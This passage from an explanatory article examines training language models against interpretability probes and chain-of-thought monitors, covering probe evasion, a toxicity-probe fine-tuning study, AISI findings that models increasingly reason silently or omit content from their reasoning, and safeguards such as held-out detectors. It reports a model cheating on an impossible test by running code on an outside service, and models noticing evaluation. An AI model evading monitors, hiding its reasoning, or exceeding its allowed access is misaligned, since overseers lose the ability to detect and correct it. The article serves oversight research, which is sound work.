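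The author and a commenter also disagree about which way of using a probe in reinforcement learning is more worrying. If training calculates gradients through the probe, every update includes the exact change that would lower the probe's score. If the score is only part of the reward, the model has to find such changes by trial and error, which the author finds less worrying. The commenter suspects the reverse, because gradients might defeat only that one probe, while evasion learned from reward might generalise to others.

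The author also questions how much there is to lose, because they have not yet seen a trustworthy lie detector. This weakens the case for protecting today's internal probes, but not the case for protecting written reasoning, which the author describes as easy to read and clearly useful.

### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire develops and sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using them to select what a model learns from each training example. If the training text solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate, developers could keep the mathematics and discard the pirate talk.

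Goodfire acknowledges that the simplest methods fail. If developers delete the pirate-related part of each update, the model finds another way to express the same thing, and a model trained directly against a probe learns to fool it. The company says that methods which avoid "fighting backprop" do better. (Backpropagation is the calculation that determines how each parameter should change.)

In Goodfire's main example, a probe running on a frozen copy of the model detects hallucinations (invented facts) and supplies a reward for reinforcement learning. Goodfire reports that the method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activity.

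Because the probe reads the frozen copy's activity, the trained model can lower the reading only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activity. It could still learn to write false statements that the copy does not register as false, so developers would need to check the facts independently.

Goodfire suggests keeping an independent check by using tools that need little compute during training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It concedes that many current tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so one kind of change could defeat several of them. It also says all its potential solutions are hypothetical until someone tests them extensively. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that any training pressure on what a tool reads eventually degrades the tool.

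### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured both the behaviour and the monitor. They used a version of the small language model Gemma-3-1B that had no alignment training, because the standard version rarely writes toxic text. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier judged whether each response was toxic. The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict those judgements from activity in the model's 20th layer.

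They used the probes in two ways. For direct preference optimisation, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and training favoured the response the probe scored least toxic over the one it scored most toxic. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to choose the pairs. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments with the probe's estimate of toxicity added to the loss, and the gradients passed through the frozen probe, as in the formula above.

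Afterwards they measured how well three kinds of probe separated toxic responses from harmless ones: the probes used in training, probes kept out of training, and new probes fitted to the trained model. The scores are AUCs, as in the X-ray experiments.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
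| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22–23% of the time. Preference training with a probe lowered this to about 15%, and the probes kept working. Training with the text classifier lowered it slightly more. In the imitation experiment, the penalty barely limited the increase in toxicity. Raising *λ* as high as 1,000 in a side experiment had no consistent benefit.

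Each rate comes from only 100 prompts and one training run. The three-point improvement in the imitation experiment is therefore a difference of three responses, which could easily be chance. The two experiments also differ in more than the training method, because one used the model's own responses and the other used toxic human comments.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserves the probes because it rewards the model for keeping toxic and harmless responses distinct. Another possible reason is that the probe only chooses between finished texts, so no gradient passes through it. But that would not explain why detection was worse after training with the text classifier instead of a probe. If this difference is real, a monitor can deteriorate even when developers keep it out of training.

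Wehner and Fritz conclude that fitting new probes restores detection, but their evidence is thin. In the imitation experiment with one probe, the AUC was 0.942 for the training probe and 0.973 for the new ones. In the other runs, the new probes scored at most 0.005 higher than the training probes, and sometimes lower. None of the training probes had failed badly, so the study could not test whether fitting new probes restores detection after a monitor has stopped working.

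A probe with a high AUC can also fail in practice, because AUC measures only how the probe ranks responses. Suppose a probe gives toxic responses a score of 0.8 and harmless ones 0.2, and flags anything above 0.5. If training halves both scores, the AUC is still perfect but the probe flags nothing. Wehner and Fritz believe that a milder version of this happened in their imitation experiment, and that lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

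Toxicity is visible in the text, so developers do not need a probe to find it. Wehner and Fritz note that, according to earlier work on deception, training against a detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. They also could not tell whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the responses.

### Why visible reasoning is worth preserving

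Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a plan before the model carries it out and help explain an action afterwards. It may also suggest which of two goals an agent was pursuing when both would have led to the same action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes monitoring this text as an imperfect and possibly fragile safeguard, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

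In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, explains that developers commonly have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning so that they can stop it before it causes harm. AISI reported in December 2026 that this safeguard is weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties the safeguard depends on are deteriorating, some faster than the researchers had expected.

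Reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

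Leaving monitors out of the training loss will not be enough to keep them reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some architectural changes make a model better at reasoning without writing its reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

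Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that carries more information about the model's own output. The reward does not use a monitor, so it gives the model no direct incentive to fool one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward alone does not guarantee that the reasoning gives the model's real reasons, because text that only announces the answer also carries information about the output.

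### Safeguards

Developers who train on a monitor's readings should keep at least one other detector out of training, preferably one that works differently, since a second linear probe may fail for the same reason as the first. They also have to limit how often they use this detector to choose between models, because retraining until a model passes selects for models that evade the detector, even if it never enters the loss. For example, if the detector misses a misbehaving model 10% of the time, independently for each training run, the chance that at least one of ten misbehaving models passes is 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

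Behavioural tests give evidence that does not depend on reading the model's internals. For example, developers can set tasks where they can verify misbehaviour directly. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. An impossible task is useful because an apparent success must involve cheating or an error in the test.

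A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

Developers can also keep a copy of the model from before the training and run the same tests on both versions. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a strict version of this approach, in which developers would evaluate the earlier model, trust the new one no more than the earlier one, and make both equally available. They would also do no capability training during or after training on interpretability signals, in case the model relearned the bad behaviour in a less visible form. These rules would limit what developers can gain from such training, since they could not use the improved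 readings to justify trusting the new model more.

The comparison requires the same monitor for both models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* points out that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, so a stronger monitor could hide that the new model is harder to read.

Finally, developers can decide in advance what would make them stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends making the monitorability of reasoning a key metric in decisions about development and deployment. For example, a rule could require that after each stage of training against a probe, developers run 1,000 tasks where they can verify misbehaviour.

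| Stage | Flagged by the training probe | Verified misbehaviour | Share of it caught by a held-out detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 89% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% | 78% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 45% |

If the rule is to stop training when the held-out detector catches less than 80% of the misbehaviour, developers would stop after stage 2 and return to the model from stage 1. With only the training probe, they would have had no reason to stop, because its reading improved at every stage.

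The 89% at stage 1 comes from about 120 cases of misbehaviour, so its sampling error is roughly six percentage points either way. With only 100 tasks, there would be about 12 cases and an error of about 18 points, too large for an 80% threshold to be useful.
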